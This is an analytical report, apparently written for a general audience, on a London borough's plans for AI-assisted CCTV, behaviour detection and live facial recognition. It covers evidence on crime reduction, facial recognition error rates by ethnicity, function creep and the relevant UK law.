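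| Cameras combined with several other measures, such as lighting | 14 | Down 34% |

The council wants its new park cameras to tackle assaults and anti-social behaviour, but the review found no significant effect on violence or disorder. The council has also chosen several busy shopping streets for live facial recognition, which are more like town centres than car parks.

A finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out a small one. The range of uncertainty for violent crime runs from a rise of about 5% to a fall of about 14%. Cameras also make some crimes more likely to be recorded, which can hide a real fall. Still, cameras are unlikely to deter a drunken fight outside a pub, because the people in it are not weighing the risk of getting caught.

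The finding that most favours the council is that crime fell by 15% in schemes where someone watched the pictures live, but did not fall significantly in schemes that only recorded them. Hammersmith and Fulham's operators can watch only a fraction of their cameras at once, so the rest are, in effect, only recording. Software that told operators where to look might bring more of the network closer to live monitoring. However, none of the evaluations tested whether it would, and the borough's network would already have counted as actively monitored.

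The two summaries disagree about how much to trust the review. The College rates its evidence on crime as "very strong". Gaffney and colleagues scored the review "low" on a standard checklist, partly because it did not list the details of each evaluation or assess each one for bias. They also point out that the results differ widely from place to place. About 86% of the variation between evaluations reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any one borough.

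Later work has not changed the picture much. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* lists a 2020 follow-up by the same team, again with 76 studies, which found the largest reductions where security staff ran the cameras. It also lists a smaller 2017 review by Alexandrie, limited to randomised trials and natural experiments (studies in which chance or outside events decided where cameras went). Those seven studies found that crime fell by 24% to 28% on public streets and in urban underground stations but did not fall in parking facilities, almost the reverse of the larger review's findings. This is more encouraging for a council with cameras on streets, though most of the reduction was in property crime.

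### Whether anyone comes

Two sets of results from Newark, New Jersey, suggest that noticing crimes is not enough to reduce them. The city's police put up cameras in high-crime areas and had operators watch them live. The US government's CrimeSolutions rates the scheme "Ineffective" in *Police-Monitored Closed-Circuit Television (CCTV) Cameras in Newark, New Jersey*. Two studies found no meaningful effect on shootings, other violence or thefts from cars, although one found that fewer cars were stolen.

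Researchers then ran a randomised trial with the same network. They paired 38 groups of cameras by the number of calls to the police and randomly chose one group from each pair. The chosen cameras had an extra operator for 40 four-hour shifts. Two patrol units responded only to what that operator saw, according to *Detection of Crime, Resource Deployment, and Predictors of Success*, the archive of the trial's data. *Financial Implications of Merging Proactive CCTV Monitoring and Directed Police Patrol* (Piza, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2016) reports that crime fell significantly around the chosen cameras compared with the others. The fall included violent crime and disorder, which ordinary CCTV has not been shown to reduce.

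The trial cannot separate the effect of the operator from that of the patrol cars. Behaviour detection might do part of the operator's job, but it would not provide the cars. Hammersmith and Fulham is better placed than many councils because its operators can radio both the police and the Law Enforcement Team. Gaffney and colleagues note that in 13 English schemes from the early 2000s, control rooms often had no direct line to the police and had to dial 999. But if the police are as short-staffed as the council says, a faster alert may not bring officers to the scene any sooner.

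### The nearest thing to a controlled test of AI

*Optimizing the Use of Video Technology to Improve Criminal Justice Outcomes* (Lawrence, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) is the closest controlled study of analytics on a street camera network. It evaluated an upgrade in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, that expanded the police network from 42 cameras to 87 by January 2018. The upgrade included nine cameras that read number plates and alerted operators to wanted vehicles. Another 17 turned automatically towards a junction when nearby microphones detected a gunshot.

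The researchers measured the change in crime around the cameras, then compared it with the change in similar places without them.

| Crime and place | Before and after | Compared with similar places |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime near the gunshot-linked cameras | Down 32% | 3% higher, not significant |
| Violent crime around the number-plate cameras | Down 12% | 3% lower, not significant |
| Vehicle theft around the number-plate cameras | Down 25% | 9% higher, not significant |
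| Violent crime at all junctions with new cameras | Down 17% | 25% higher, significant |

Crime was falling across Milwaukee, where a new police chief had taken over in the same quarter, and it fell about as much in places without the technology. The one-third drop in violence in the middle column therefore does not by itself show that smart cameras reduced violence. Lawrence and colleagues think the last row reflects operators seeing crimes the police would otherwise have missed, so it probably does not mean that cameras caused violence.

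The technology also worked badly at first. The gunshot-linked cameras zoomed in and filmed the pavement, sometimes for hours, when they should have zoomed out to film people running away. Number-plate alerts covered the screens and overwhelmed operators. The network ran on Genetec software, as Hammersmith and Fulham's does, though the two councils' products and settings may have little else in common. But investigators liked having the number-plate records, and most of the staff interviewed wanted more number-plate cameras.

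The samples were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Neither technology was designed to recognise behaviour, and nobody appears to have published a comparable study of behaviour detection.

### Solving crimes afterwards

The evidence for cameras is stronger for investigating crimes than for preventing them. *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (Ashby, 2017) analysed 251,195 crimes that British Transport Police recorded on the railways between 2011 and 2015. Supervisors had to state at the end of each investigation whether CCTV had been useful, and they said it had in 29% of all cases and 65% of those where a recording existed. The police solved 55.7% of robberies with useful CCTV and 8.9% of those without it.

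That gap overstates what the cameras achieved. Useful footage may be more common in cases that were easier to solve anyway, and supervisors may be more likely to call footage useful when they have just solved the case. Ashby warns that the study cannot establish cause. Even so, the difference for robbery is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. Railway stations also have far more cameras than most streets. *How do close circuit television cameras impact crimes and clearances* found only limited evidence that police in Milwaukee solved more crimes on streets where they had cameras.

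Software search might help in some of the cases where Ashby found that CCTV did not. In 29% of all cases no camera covered the place, and software cannot change that. In another 20%, officers never asked for the recording. Some already had enough evidence, but others may have been put off by the amount of footage to watch, such as eight hours for a bicycle stolen at an unknown time during a working day. The longer the period in which a crime could have happened, the less often officers had footage or found it useful. A search that takes seconds would help in cases with a long period to check, if officers asked for the footage in time. The council said in 2023 that it deleted recordings after 30 days unless someone had requested them.

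So the best evidence supports the part of the upgrade that searches recordings, and it supports behaviour detection much less.

### What the borough's arrest figures show

The council usually measures its cameras' success by the number of arrests they helped the police make. It has published five such figures since 2023.

| Period | Assisted arrests | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Year to May 2023 | More than 1,000 | More than 83 |
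| Financial year 2023/24 | 535 | About 45 |
| Calendar year 2024 | 754 | About 63 |
| January to August 2025 | 634 | About 79 |
| January to early August 2026 | 338 | About 47 |

The periods differ in length, and two overlap between January and March 2024. Monthly averages make them easier to compare, but they show no steady rise as the network grew. The highest average comes from when the council had almost 2,000 cameras, and one of the lowest comes from 2026, when it had more than 2,200 and was installing the first AI-capable ones. This doesn't show that the new cameras reduced arrests, because operators may have changed how they log cases, or the police may have had fewer officers to send. The council's wording has also changed, from cases in which operators "helped" to cases in which they "directly supported" an arrest, which may be a narrower test.

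A rise in arrests calls for the same caution. It can mean better detection, more crime or more police, and there is no similar borough without the cameras to compare with. Some of these arrests would also have happened without CCTV. If a shop assistant has already phoned the police and an operator follows the thief for two streets, the operator may have made the arrest possible or only made it quicker, and the figure includes it either way.

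A better figure would be the number of incidents that operators saw before anyone reported them. The council could start counting those now, before it connects most of the 500 cameras, to have a baseline for judging the alerts.

### Croydon's fixed facial recognition cameras

The Metropolitan Police cite their Croydon pilot as proof that smart cameras cut crime. From October 2025 to March 2026, the force used fixed live facial recognition cameras at both ends of the high street. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 24 operations and 173 arrests, with one false alert among the more than 470,000 people who walked past. Recorded crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, and recorded violence against women and girls was 21% lower.

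The pilot's arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, and are more convincing than the borough's figures for assisted arrests. One of those arrested was a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years and whom the police were apparently unlikely to find by other means.

The fall in crime is much harder to interpret. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests took about 101 hours, so the cameras were on for a little over 2% of the six months. They could still have affected crime the rest of the time by leading to the arrest of prolific offenders or making people wary of the area. But officers were present at every operation, which may itself have had an effect. The police also chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen after an unusually bad spell often improve even if nobody intervenes.

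The year before the pilot is also an imperfect baseline. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) reports that police vans with the same technology had already visited the high street often for two years. Comparing the pilot with the year before therefore means, at least partly, comparing fixed cameras with vans. If the vans had already reduced crime, this comparison would understate the total effect of facial recognition.

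The change in crime in similar town centres over the same months would settle whether the Croydon pilot caused the fall, but the force's announcement does not give it. In Milwaukee, crime fell by three times as much, but not relative to similar areas. The force said in January 2026 that it would evaluate the pilot, but in May Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) noted that the force had offered no evidence directly linking the fall in offences against women and girls to the technology. By June, Sir Mark Rowley had cited Croydon to support the claim that "it works", in the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. That document also promised to work with councils on more sites from 2027.

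The pilot is relevant only to Hammersmith and Fulham's 20 planned live cameras, and only if police officers stand nearby while the cameras run. It did not test behaviour detection.

### A test the council could run

The council could test for itself whether alerts help by running the software on all 500 cameras and showing operators the alerts from only some of them.

A randomised trial would first group the cameras that cover the same street or square, because an alert from one camera would otherwise affect what operators saw on its neighbour. It would then pair groups with similar numbers of past incidents and randomly choose one group from each pair. For three months, operators would see alerts only from the chosen groups, while the software logged alerts from the others without showing them. The two sets of groups would then swap.

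The researchers would need a list of incidents that does not depend on the software, such as one compiled from 999 calls and patrol reports about fights in view of a camera. For each incident, they would record whether an operator was already watching when the call came in and how many minutes passed before help arrived. They would also have to count the incidents nobody phoned about and the hours operators spent on alerts.

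Suppose there are 20 incidents a day across the 500 cameras, the figure assumed earlier for false alerts. There would be about 900 in each half of the cameras over 90 days. If operators caught 30% of them in progress without alerts and 40% with alerts, they would catch 270 in one half and 360 in the other, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But if alerts reduced the number of incidents by 5%, from 900 to 855, the test could not detect it, because chance alone often produces a difference of that size. A single borough can therefore learn within months whether alerts help operators, but showing that they reduce crime would take several boroughs or several years.

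*Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision* (2018) proposed judging this kind of software by trends in reported crime and calls to the police, and by how often investigators used the video. Reported crime would be a poor main measure here because, if the software works, operators will see assaults that nobody would have reported, and recorded violence could go up.

Operators may also neglect cameras without alerts, which would make the alerts look more effective than they are. The council could check for this by switching off all alerts on randomly chosen days and counting the incidents found across the whole network.

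Operators could still watch the cameras whose alerts are hidden, so people on those streets would be no worse off than they are today. Some people will still object to hiding an alert about a real assault. The council is installing the technology in stages, so some streets will have to wait, and drawing lots for the order costs almost nothing. A university could run the analysis, which would be more persuasive than the council evaluating a service it sells to its neighbours.

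### Other uses of the money

Gaffney and colleagues report that CCTV schemes have brought a low return on average, though returns vary widely. One reason for the low return is that cameras work best against car theft, which costs less than violence. The College of Policing cites the 2019 review's suggestion that extra operators or patrol officers may be better value than adding technology such as gunshot detectors to cameras.

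The borough has budgeted £1.5 million for "AI cameras", or £500,000 a year for three years. Its Law Enforcement Team costs £4.85 million a year and had 72 officers in early 2024, which comes to about £67,000 per officer, including overheads. The camera money could therefore pay for about seven more officers for three years. Allowing for shifts and holidays, that would keep only about one extra officer on the street around the clock. Software that saved the existing 72 officers from wasted journeys could plausibly match that benefit.

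Patrols have better evidence behind them. According to CrimeSolutions, a randomised trial on the London Underground found that police patrols on high-crime platforms reduced crime and calls for help, even on days when the officers were not there. Platforms are small and enclosed, so the effect on a borough's streets could be weaker.

The value of the alerts depends mostly on how many incidents operators would otherwise have missed. In the earlier example, the software found 18 real incidents a day, or nearly 20,000 in three years. At £1.5 million, that is £76 per incident, before running costs and operators' time. If operators would have learned about nine in ten of them anyway, each additional incident found costs about £760. That could be worth paying if it gets help to someone during an assault, but not if operators only see the end of a scuffle in which nobody needed help.

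## Who would be flagged, and what else the cameras could be used for

False alerts do more harm if they keep flagging the same people. Hammersmith and Fulham's own officers listed several related risks: higher facial recognition error rates for darker-skinned people, a concentration of cameras in areas with large Black and multi-ethnic populations, the criminalisation of Black youth, and a loss of trust. Most of their analysis is about facial recognition. The risks from camera placement apply equally to behaviour detection, but the error rates do not, because software that looks for fights makes different mistakes from software that compares faces.

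### How unequal facial recognition errors are

The best measurements come from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tests the software that police forces use to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tests a live facial recognition product that Essex Police uses. Both tests used images of the same 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs of other people. The laboratory counted false matches by searching for the volunteers among the other people's photographs, where any match was an error.

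| Software and threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database search, 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Database search, 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Live, 50 | 0% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 2.67% |
| Live, 55 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.83% |
| Live, 63 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The two manufacturers score matches on different scales, so 0.8 and 55 are not comparable.)

In the database test, the rate for White people probably rests on a single error, so the exact ratio between the groups is unreliable. The gap is still far too large to be chance. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches, but the software then found only about 92% of the people who were in the database, instead of nearly all of them. It missed 13% of the Black people, 9% of the White people and 2% of the Asian people.

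When the police search the database, a false match can only affect someone with a custody photograph. If a council searched its own footage by face, it would compare a suspect with everyone who had walked past its cameras, so a false match could add an ordinary resident's movements to the map of the suspect's route.

The laboratory rated the live product "equitable" at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. But only seven false alerts remained at that setting, too few to reveal any but a very large gap. The higher threshold clearly reduces errors for everybody, but the ranking of the groups was the same as at 50.

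Those seven false alerts involved three people. Judging by the percentages, one Black woman set off five of them in ten walks past the cameras, presumably because she looked like someone in the custody photographs. Such a resemblance matters more with fixed cameras than with a police van that visits a street a few times a year. A Shepherd's Bush resident who looks like someone on the watchlist could set off an alert on the way to work every morning, until an operator recognised the problem or the other person came off the list.

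A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because it contains more lookalikes. With 18,000 faces and a threshold of 50, the laboratory expected a false alert for about one in 375 Black women who passed a camera, well above the limit of one in 1,000 that the College of Policing suggests. With 1,800 faces, the expected rate fell to about one in 3,700.

### What happens on the street

The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and had ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Officers let four of the ten people pass and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives a more recent figure of 12 false alerts in a year. These numbers are very low, but even a short stop can be unpleasant. Shaun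 Thompson, whom the cameras wrongly identified near London Bridge in February 2024, told the BBC that his stop was "intimidating" and "aggressive".

Eight of the ten people were Black. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of passers-by were Black. Chance would produce eight or more Black people out of ten about one time in 18 if half of passers-by were Black, and about one time in 600 if 30% were. The imbalance may also come from the watchlist rather than the software. A false alert requires a similar face on the watchlist, so a list with many Black people on it would produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

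The council's live cameras could produce many more false alerts than the police do, because they would run for longer. If each of the ten sites scanned 10,000 faces a day, the police rate of one false alert per 300,000 faces would mean about 120 false alerts a year.

Facial recognition can also treat ethnic groups unequally when it identifies people correctly. Computer Weekly reported that a University of Cambridge study, published in March 2026, found Essex Police's system significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than people from other ethnic groups. The finding was about people on the watchlist, so a Black offender was more likely to be caught than an equally wanted White offender. The National Physical Laboratory's results were similar, with 94% of Black men and 86% of White men correctly identified at a threshold of 55, but its groups were smaller and the difference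 could have been due to chance. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, described the Cambridge finding as cameras being more likely to "target" Black people, which could suggest that innocent people were at greater risk.

Essex Police paused its operations and then chose a threshold of 55. The force argues in *Live Facial Recognition: Algorithm Performance, Testing and Threshold Setting* (2026) that neither study found the software disproportionately flagging people who were not on the watchlist, and that its own records show no disparity in alerts or arrests.

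### Whether the safeguards hold

The tests suggest that a careful user can make facial recognition much fairer by choosing a strict threshold, but users have a reason not to. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey found that forces had complained that a more accurate version of the database search gave them fewer potential suspects, and had successfully lobbied to use one they knew was biased. A control room under pressure to find a burglar would be tempted to loosen its threshold for the same reason. Hammersmith and Fulham could guard against this by publishing its threshold and recording who changes it.

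The other main safeguard is human checking, which the police require and the council has promised. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that a trained user and an investigating officer must both look at every potential match from the database and seek other evidence. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know this. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, inspectors found a few cases where officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. They also found people searching with blurred pictures. Stills from street cameras are often blurred, so a council would have this problem more than most other users.

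Outside scrutiny was also slow. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the database's bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. The government has since bought a replacement, which the Home Office says can be set to give high accuracy with no significant difference between groups, so the council need not accept a product with large gaps between them.

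None of these figures describes Hammersmith and Fulham's own software. The council could ask its supplier for results broken down by ethnicity, sex and age at the threshold it intends to use, with a watchlist of realistic size.

### Where cameras go and whom people choose to check

Even unbiased software would produce unequal results if some people passed the cameras more often. Someone who walks past a camera ten times a week has ten times as many chances of a false alert as someone who passes once. The London Assembly published figures showing that more than half of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition operations in 2024 were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than average. The police say they choose places by crime rates, and Garbett quotes their definition of a hotspot as an area in the top quarter for crime or for its rate of increase. A borough that uses crime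 figures to place cameras will put more in some communities than others without anyone intending it. People in those communities are also more likely to be victims of the crimes the cameras are meant to stop, so they also stand to gain from the extra surveillance.

Bias can also come from people's choices about whom to search for. In South Wales, police officers can photograph someone on a smartphone and check the face against a database. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports that 24% of the people officers chose to scan in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, compared with 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested. The officers scanned 271 people, including 14 children, two of them under ten. Council operators make similar choices when they decide whose face or clothes to search for.

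### What is known about behaviour detection

Behaviour detection has no equivalent of the laboratory's tables. The London and French trials did not break down false alerts by ethnicity, age or disability, and Big Brother Watch's warning that the software will flag ordinary behaviour is a prediction. Any estimate of who would be flagged has to come from research on people and from how the software works.

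People judge the same movement differently depending on who makes it. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Birt Duncan showed White American students a video of an argument that ended in an ambiguous shove. About three-quarters of the students called the shove violent when a Black man shoved a White man, but fewer than one in five did when a White man shoved a Black man. The experiment is 50 years old and took place in another country, so the size of the effect may not apply to people labelling training clips today. But those people make the same kind of judgement, and a classifier trained on biased labels learns to reproduce the bias. A system that reduces people to stick figures before scoring them would be less prone to this because it removes skin colour. It could still learn from differences in dress, gesture or the places where the clips were filmed.

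Without the software, operators choose which screens to watch, and their choices aren't neutral either. In the 1990s, the criminologists Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong observed British CCTV control rooms and found that operators disproportionately watched young men and Black people, often for no obvious reason. Alerts might make surveillance fairer by drawing attention to events rather than people's appearance, but nobody has shown that they do.

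Some groups are at risk because they move, or stay still, in ways that resemble what the software looks for:

- **Disabled people.** A person with involuntary arm movements could trigger an aggression alert, and someone who gets out of a wheelchair to sit on the grass could trigger a fall alert. Training clips are unlikely to include many people with either condition.
- **People in mental distress.** Pacing, shouting or staying in one place for a long time may all raise an alert. TfL deliberately looked for some of these signs in order to prevent suicides, so an alert can help if the person who responds is there to help.
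- **Rough sleepers.** The trials provide real evidence here. Software at Willesden Green flagged people sleeping at the entrances, and in France it mistook homeless people for abandoned luggage.
- **Teenagers in groups.** They play-fight, and they gather in places without spending money. A rule that counts people standing together will flag them more often than adults, who can afford to meet in a pub.

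The response to an alert matters as much as how often alerts occur. The software does some good if an alert about a rough sleeper leads an operator to send an outreach worker, but it becomes a nuisance to that person if alerts bring a patrol every night to move them on.

The council could cheaply measure whether false alerts affect some groups more than others. In the earlier example, ten cameras on a silent trial would produce about 260 false alerts in a month. If teenagers made up 20% of the people on those streets but 30% of the false alerts, they would account for 78 instead of the expected 52, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance if the alerts involved different people. Rarer groups would need staged tests with volunteers, like those the laboratory used for faces.

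### How a system grows

Critics fear function creep, which can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Once the council has connected its cameras to servers for one purpose, such as finding stolen cars, it can use the same pictures for many others. The expensive part is already in place, so adding a function may need only a licence or a changed setting. Officials compare each new function with the system they already have. If they already use the cameras to find burglars, finding fly-tippers seems a small step, and finding litter a small step after that. An alert, a face search and a month of footage together also reveal much more about a person than any one of them. After enough small steps, the borough has a system that councillors might have rejected if anyone had proposed it all at once.

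The argument is weakest where it assumes that officials will always keep expanding what the cameras do. They sometimes decide against a function, at least when it annoys staff or does not work. TfL switched off its litter and e-scooter alerts, and some councils own cameras capable of facial recognition but have never used them for it.

The borough's record gives the argument some support. The council approved facial recognition less than fourteen months after an officer ruled it out in a 2024 discussion. He also said then that AI was "not going to be used for spyware or anything like that", according to Biometric Update's *Hammersmith and Fulham builds on largest CCTV network per person in UK*. At the time, the council planned to put the borough "at the forefront of innovation", an aim with no clear end point.

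Drones are a smaller example. The press announcement mentioned possible trials against fly-tipping, while Hammersmith and Fulham Council's *CCTV and Artificial Intelligence*, the record of the cabinet's decision, describes them more broadly as "an enforcement aid". The council has also shown interest in linking street lighting to antisocial behaviour. Brighter lights in a troubled alley would worry few people. There is no public plan to let camera alerts trigger the lights, but that would be more concerning because the software would then change the lighting without an operator reviewing the alert.

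The network also extends beyond the borough. Hammersmith and Fulham Council's *H&F now commands CCTV network across west London* describes 100 cameras that the council watches for Westminster, which pays for them. They are in residential areas. There is no evidence that Hammersmith and Fulham runs behaviour detection on this footage. If it did, Westminster residents could not vote out the council running the software, and would have to complain to their own council, which does not operate it.

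Supporters can reply that councillors can approve or refuse each extension in public. The cabinet's 2025 decision was open to "call-in", which lets other councillors ask for a decision to be reconsidered, and the full council debated the scheme afterwards. That is a fair defence of facial recognition, but it works less well for behaviour detection, which was not on the cabinet's list. Even the full council's motion, in the minutes published by Hammersmith and Fulham Council, supports AI for "features such as" three examples, which does not limit it to those three.

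Later changes to the system may get less attention. The decision on the contract for AI-assisted operations went to an executive director, and Hammersmith & Fulham Council gave public notice of it because the spending was above £300,000. Switching on a function in software the council already owns could cost nothing, so it might never reach that threshold. A decision can also count as "key" if it significantly affects people in several wards, but somebody has to judge that it does. The council could require a published decision by councillors for every new function and every new purpose for an old one.

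Councils also have limited power to refuse facial recognition where the police own the cameras. Newham's councillors voted in January 2023 against the use of live facial recognition in their borough, but Garbett counts 31 police deployments there between that vote and early 2026. The force as a whole went from three deployments in 2020 to 231 in 2025, so the use of a system can grow a great deal without the system gaining any new function. A council that owns its cameras has more control, provided it does not give police open access to them.

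### What other councils do with AI cameras

| Council | What the cameras look for | Use of faces | Public consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Tyneside | Unusual activity, such as large groups; people and vehicles by description | Watchlist on 193 cameras | None |
| Preston | Not specified, though the stated aims include tackling violence and aggression | Enabled on 130 cameras, watchlist on one | None |
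| Harlow | Suspicious activity, number plates | Planned | None mentioned in its announcement |
| Brent | "Suspicious movement" at fly-tipping hotspots | None mentioned | None mentioned in its announcement |

North Tyneside has gone furthest. Liberty Investigates found that Northumbria Police can ask for people to be added to the watchlist, that the council also uses the cameras to search for vulnerable people, and that many of the cameras are in housing blocks. Tenants there cannot avoid a camera between the street and their front door. North Tyneside Council's announcement mentions that the system can blur faces but not that it can recognise them. It puts the initial cost at about £300,000 for more than 200 cameras, less than the cost of replacing the old system. The AI comes with the new cameras, so a council in that position hardly has to make a separate decision to buy it.

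Preston's figure of 130 cameras overstates what the council does. The council told Liberty Investigates that its only watchlist is on an indoor camera and consists of people banned from the town hall. The camera is at a centre where residents go for help with benefits and welfare. Ministers promote the technology for catching criminals, but here the council uses it to recognise people it has excluded from its own building.

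Harlow Council, in Essex, announced a network costing nearly £500,000, of which £200,000 came from the county's police, fire and crime commissioner. It wants to identify shoplifters and fly-tippers, deal with antisocial behaviour in blocks of flats, and monitor crowds at its summer show. The council made these aims public from the start, so Harlow is an example of a system designed for broad use rather than one whose uses expanded over time.

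Brent Council's use of AI cameras against littering partly answers Jasleen Chaggar's question about whether councils would use them against minor offences. The council reported that one camera caught three offences in 24 hours: a dumped fish tank, cardboard left on the pavement, and a man who threw rubbish across a footway instead of using the bin ahead of him. Many residents will approve, and nothing suggests that Brent identifies anyone by face. But the case shows how quickly a council that issues fines can extend AI cameras to littering.

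### Whether people change what they do

Cameras could discourage people from legal activities, such as joining a protest or visiting a clinic. The main London evidence is a 2019 report by the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advised the mayor. According to Garbett, it found that younger people and those from Asian, Black and Mixed ethnic groups were much more likely to say they would stay away from events monitored by live facial recognition. These groups are also among those with the most reason to worry about errors.

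Survey answers about avoiding cameras are a weak guide to what people do, since someone who objects to a camera outside Shepherd's Bush Market may still need to buy food there. The survey was also about police facial recognition at events and was done several years before the technology was in routine use. People may have grown used to it or become more wary of it since. Evidence from actual behaviour is mostly about the internet. The legal scholar Jon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by the US government. His finding shows that law-abiding people sometimes change their habits when they think someone is watching, although reading an article in private is different from walking down a street.

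Cameras could also have the opposite effect. If they make a woman feel safe enough to walk home instead of taking a taxi, they have widened her choices. The council could look for both effects by surveying residents before and after it switches on a new function, and asking which places they avoid and why. Counting pedestrians would be cheaper but could miss the problem, since a few hundred people staying away from a demonstration would barely change a street's weekly total.

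### What could leak

A collection of face templates is a lasting risk for the people in it because they can't replace their faces as they could a stolen password. A template works best with the software that made it, which makes it less useful to a thief, but researchers have reconstructed recognisable faces from templates. In 2019 security researchers found an unprotected online database belonging to Biostar 2, a system that controls entry to buildings. It contained more than a million fingerprint records as well as facial recognition data.

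In a borough camera network, a record of someone's movements may be more sensitive than their face template. A month of movements could show where a person sleeps, worships or receives medical treatment. An abusive former partner could get that record from a friend in the control room, without hacking the system. Each organisation with access adds people who could misuse it. Preston already lets Lancashire Police officers view its live feeds during investigations.

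Deleting data is the surest protection against theft, but deletion rules can fail. The police inspectorate found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. A council that made face templates only for particular investigations would put fewer of them at risk if it failed to delete them.

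## Whether the scheme is lawful and who oversees it

The legal advice in the September 2025 cabinet report was that there were "no legal impediments" to the scheme, because section 163 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets a council install cameras. A council needs a legal power for anything it does, but it can still break privacy, data protection or equality law in the way it uses that power.

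### What section 163 covers

Section 163 lets a council provide, operate and maintain equipment for recording images of events if it thinks doing so will promote "the prevention of crime or the welfare of the victims of crime" in its area. It must consult the chief officer of police first.

Parliament passed the section when operators watched CCTV on screens and recorded it on videotape, so it does not mention software that interprets the pictures. A court would probably not treat that omission as a bar to using such software. Councils also have a general power, under the Local Government Act 1972, to do things that help them carry out their functions, and alerts about fights or knives help operators use cameras to prevent crime.

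Section 163 is a worse fit for fall detection, since people who fall are not usually victims of crime. It is also a worse fit for another project in the council's AI programme, a pilot that Altun describes as using object detection in CCTV to survey road users and monitor compliance. The council would need a different power for these uses, but it could easily find one, most likely in the Localism Act 2011, which lets councils do almost anything an individual can do unless another law forbids it.

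The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 can also apply when operators follow one person from camera to camera. Under the Act, planned covert surveillance of a particular person needs authorisation, and a council must also get a magistrate's approval. Operators would probably need both if they planned to track a suspected drug dealer for a week without the dealer's knowledge, even though the cameras are in plain view. They don't need either to react to a robbery in progress. Councils can use this power only for offences that carry at least six months in prison, such as fly-tipping, and a few others, such as selling alcohol to children, so they can't use it for littering.

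### What the right to privacy demands

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it binding on councils. A council may interfere with this right only if clear and accessible rules govern its actions, it has a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and the interference is proportionate to that aim.

People keep some of this protection in the street. In 1995 a CCTV operator for Brentwood council in Essex saw Geoffrey Peck with a knife on the high street and alerted the police, who found that he had tried to kill himself. The council later gave the footage to the media to show how useful its cameras were. The High Court in London held that the council could do this under its general powers and section 163, which Hammersmith and Fulham also relies on. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2003 that the council had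 a legal basis, but found that the release violated Article 8 because the council could have asked for Peck's consent or hidden his face properly.

The European court accepted in the same case that simply watching a public place through a camera does not normally interfere with private life, but recording it systematically may. Software pushes CCTV further towards systematic recording because it can turn hours of footage that nobody would have watched into a searchable record.

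### When footage counts as biometric data

Data protection law applies to footage of anyone the council could identify, whether or not it tries to. The council must have a specific purpose, use no more data than it needs, and delete the data when it no longer needs it. Stricter rules apply to biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. Data legally counts as biometric if it comes from specific technical processing, relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allows or confirms that person's unique identification.

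| What the software produces | Biometric data? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary video of a face | No, until software processes it to identify someone |
| Face template compared with a watchlist | Yes, even if there is no match |
| Stick figure used to detect a punch | Probably not |
| Record of a person's walk used to recognise them again | Probably yes |
| Search for a red dress | No, because clothing is not a bodily characteristic |
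| Numbers describing clothes and build together | Unclear |

Behaviour detection can therefore escape the strictest rules although it analyses people's bodies. In the definition, "behavioural" refers to traits that reveal who someone is, such as a distinctive walk, rather than to actions such as fighting. Software that detects a punch without trying to identify who threw it does not meet the third part of the definition. The law treats comparing a face with a list as especially sensitive, but a judgement that a stranger looks aggressive may get only ordinary protection, even though it can be less reliable and harder to disprove.

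The law gives special protection to information about someone's health, and a fall alert or a video of involuntary movements might reveal a medical condition. The law separately restricts data about alleged offences. An alert that labels an identifiable man as violent could fall under that restriction, particularly if the council stores it and passes it to the police. In 2022 the ICO warned organisations about technologies that infer emotions from faces, voices or body movements. It considered them immature and likely to discriminate, but did not ban them.

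The council needs a stronger justification for face searches, usually that they are necessary for a substantial public interest such as detecting crime. The ICO's past findings suggest this is hard to show. In 2021 the ICO reported on six organisations outside policing that had used or planned to use live facial recognition in public places. None had fully justified it, and all had stopped using it or dropped their plans.

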